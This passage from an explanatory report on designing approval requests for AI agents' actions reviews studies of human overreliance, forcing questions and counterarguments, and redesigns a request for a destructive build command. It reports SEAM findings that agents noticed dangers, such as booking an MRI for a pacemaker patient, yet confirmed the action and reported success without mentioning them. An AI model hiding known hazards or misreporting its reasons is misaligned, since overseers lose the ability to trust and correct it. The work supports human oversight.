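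The wording of the question may matter too. When Warren and colleagues asked people in a small pilot whether each claim was true, people read the documents and often ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study use of the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction, and added the time limit. An approval request could make the opposite change. Asking "Should these files be deleted?" instead of "Approve the agent's action?" may draw attention to the files rather than the agent.

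### Linking claims to evidence

Each claim should have its own link to the event or line that supports it. The claim "Deletes the repository history" could link to line 12 of the Makefile and the list of deleted files. A single "View details" link under five claims would leave the reader to work out which detail supports which claim.

Links can also reassure people who don't use them properly. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see evidence for them, and some didn't look at every screenshot attached to a claim. In the third study, people often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant complained that citations lead the reader along the path the agent took. If the agent looked in the wrong place, every link may lead to a real page that doesn't settle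 the question.

Highlighting the source text may be safer than adding a written explanation. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that an AI's written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlights in the source text had no significant effect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a highlight selects part of the input, whereas a written explanation can go beyond it. A highlight can still mark the wrong line, but that line is always in the source. The tutoring result is evidence that highlights did less harm, but it doesn't show that they helped people catch mistakes.

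### Who wrote each part

A reader should be able to distinguish the exact command, a recorded effect and the agent's opinion. Short labels such as "Command", "Recorded in a trial run" and "The agent's reason" are enough.

Nobody seems to have tested such labels in approval requests. There is evidence that people want to know the source of what they read and will guess if it isn't given. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their documents, some participants tried to infer them from the format and language, and often took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. Readers could make the same assumption about a fluent rationale with a few numbers in it. Labels can also mislead, as when participants in the study by Iannone and colleagues switched to a security fix because they believed a person had written it.

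The agent's reason needs a label partly because the agent may leave out something it has noticed. *SEAM* (2026) used pairs of tasks, one harmful and one harmless, to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one harmful task, an agent wrote in its reasoning that the booking was for an MRI scan, which is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, but it confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the danger. This happened in roughly 50% to 87% of harmful runs with written reasoning, depending on the model and its settings.

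An approval request could quote such remarks from the agent's reasoning beside the action. The absence of a remark would prove little, because when the models worked without written reasoning, 98.8% of their harmful runs contained no mention of the fact that made the action dangerous.

### Forming a view before reading the rationale

If a rationale sways people, the request could show it only after they have looked at the action. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. One version required people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. People tended to dislike the versions that reduced overreliance most.

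Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Those people may be the most likely to approve a proposal without reading it.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles an approval request. In it, 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps. Participants rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use, answered questions, then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback.

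One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder, and adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit. But participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a product team that relied on user feedback would probably choose the less effective questions.

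For `make clean && make`, the question might be "This assumes you don't need anything that `clean` deletes. Is that right?" This would work only if the software had identified the assumption. Ghosh and colleagues prepared their questions in advance, but an agent that has misread a project may not identify its own assumptions.

Withholding the rationale also has a drawback, because the stated purpose can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. The person should therefore see the rationale before giving a final answer. If every request came with a compulsory question, people would soon click through it without thinking, so it makes more sense to reserve the question for actions that are hard to undo.

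### The case against the action

A rationale gives the case for an action, but the request could also include the case against it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in the most detail in *Adjust for Trust*, where they matched the argument to how much each person trusted the AI.

Participants worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answers were right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in an overconfident one. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

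Doctors' trust in the AI affected their next decision. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried several remedies, and compared the results with those of people who got none.

| What people saw | When | Result at that level of trust |
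|---|---|---|
| Three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer | Trust of 4 or less | Rejection of right answers fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| One or two reasons the answer might be wrong | High trust | Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| A ten-second pause before the final answer | High trust | Acceptance of wrong answers fell |
| An "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds | Low trust | No clear benefit |

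When trust was high, the combined rate of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones fell by 19% to 36%, so the reasons against the AI's answer seem to have done more than make people cautious.

Showing the same reasons on every problem worked less well. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse with constant counterarguments than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining arguments that always appear.

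Combining both kinds of argument also helped when a real language model, the small LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave the advice. The test compared two groups of 30 people. When trust was low or high, people's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. When trust was high, they accepted wrong answers less often, with the rate falling from 56.4% to 42.4%.

Approval requests differ from this experiment in two ways. The results cover only problems on which the participant had first disagreed with the AI, whereas someone reading an approval request often has no answer of their own. Participants also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, and they reported their trust in it each time. A product would have to estimate trust from behaviour, and the estimates from the best of five methods had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust people reported.

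It is also uncomfortable for software to show sceptical users reasons to agree and trusting users reasons to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the software does this. For approval requests, it would be simpler to show every user the case against an action when it could cause lasting damage.

Somebody still has to write that case, and *SEAM* gives some reason to ask for it separately instead of hoping the agent will volunteer it. When asked directly, with reasoning turned on, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of harmless ones. The same models often went ahead when they came across the hazard during a task. But a model that hasn't seen the Makefile could give only a vague warning about deleting files.

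### What the software doesn't know

When a display leaves out what an agent could not find, people may assume that nothing is wrong. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other two designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The researchers therefore separated unknown requirements from contradicted ones in their final design.

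The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built also separates "unknown" from "violation", since the two call for different responses. When they withheld some of the monitor's records and made it block every unknown case, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Treating unknown cases as safe would have let some violations through. A person can sometimes supply the missing fact, but only if the request specifies what it is. "Could not determine whether the accountant's assistant has access" gives the user something to find out, while "Some effects may be unknown" is no help because it could appear on every request.

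Longer explanations of uncertainty may not help. In the fact-checking study, they listed the passages that had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. Some people used them to decide when to trust the AI less, but others found them hard to follow, and the explanations did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI.

### Matching formats to actions and readers

The best combination depends on the action and what the reader already knows. In the table, an expert is someone who could have carried out the action without the agent. "Evidence" means that at least one experiment with people supports the entry's main idea, though usually in a similar task rather than the same one. "Reasoning" means that the entry follows from how the format works and nobody has tested it with such readers.

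| Action | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | Small diffs, each with one purpose, and a note on what to look for (evidence) | A plain description of the effect and a working preview, with the diff below (reasoning) |
| Shell command | The exact command, its effects in a trial run, and any script it starts (reasoning) | The effects in plain words, then the exact command with each part explained (reasoning) |
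| Message | The full text, every recipient, and the origin of any attachment, beside the user's restriction (reasoning) | The same (evidence) |
| Payment | Recipient, total, renewal and spending limit, with the raw transaction one click away (reasoning) | The same fields with a plain-language summary (evidence) |
| Permission change | The old and new settings, and every account or link affected (reasoning) | Who will gain access and what they will be able to do (reasoning) |

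The evidence on file edits comes from code review, the evidence on messages comes from the ledger study, and the evidence on payments comes from Qin and Duan's wallet screens, which have coloured risk labels. The shell command entries are based on reasoning because the tests of effects reports used an AI model as the reader instead of a person.

### The running example, redesigned

Here is an invented example of a request to run `make clean && make` in the destructive workspace, where "clean" deletes the source code. The software ran the command on a copy of the project before asking.

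| Label on the screen | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| You asked | "Delete the build files and recompile." |
| Command | `make clean && make`, in `~/app` |
| Recorded in a trial run on a copy, with the network off | Deleted all 41 files in `src/` [show files]. Deleted `.git/`, the repository's history [show files]. Left `build/` in place. Could not recompile, because no source code was left. Your own files have not changed. |
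| Cause | Makefile, line 12: `rm -rf src/ .git/` [show surrounding lines]. The agent has not edited this file. |
| Not known | Whether another copy of the source code or history exists |
| Your view so far | Do you want to delete these files? Yes / No / Not sure |

Once the person has answered, the rest of the request appears below:

| Label on the screen | What the person reads |
|---|---|
| The agent's reason, written before the trial run | "You asked for a fresh build, so I will clear out the old build files first and then recompile." |
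| The case against, written by a second AI model | "You asked to delete build files. This deletes the source code instead and leaves the build files where they are." |
| Your decision | Don't apply / Apply the changes from the trial run / Tell the agent what to do instead |

The agent's reason is still fluent and wrong, but the person now reads it after a list of the source files that the trial run deleted. The second model's objection is specific because it received the trial run's results. "Apply" keeps the result of the trial run instead of running the command again. There is no "don't ask again" button because the Makefile could change later.

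In the harmless workspace, the request could be much shorter. It would quote the instruction and the command, show that the trial run deleted only `build/` and recompiled the program, and include the agent's reason on the same screen. The extra question and the case against would appear only when a trial run deletes files that existed before the session and that the software can't recreate.

Even the full request leaves some questions unanswered. It can't show whether a colleague has a copy of the repository on a laptop or, with the network off, what would have happened after a download. In the harmless workspace, it shows that the program compiled, but not what the program will do when somebody runs it. The agent's stated reason also may not be what led it to propose the command.

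The request also can't show what the user wants. Someone might have written that Makefile to wipe a disposable copy of the project after a demonstration, and the alarming list of deleted files would then describe the result they wanted.
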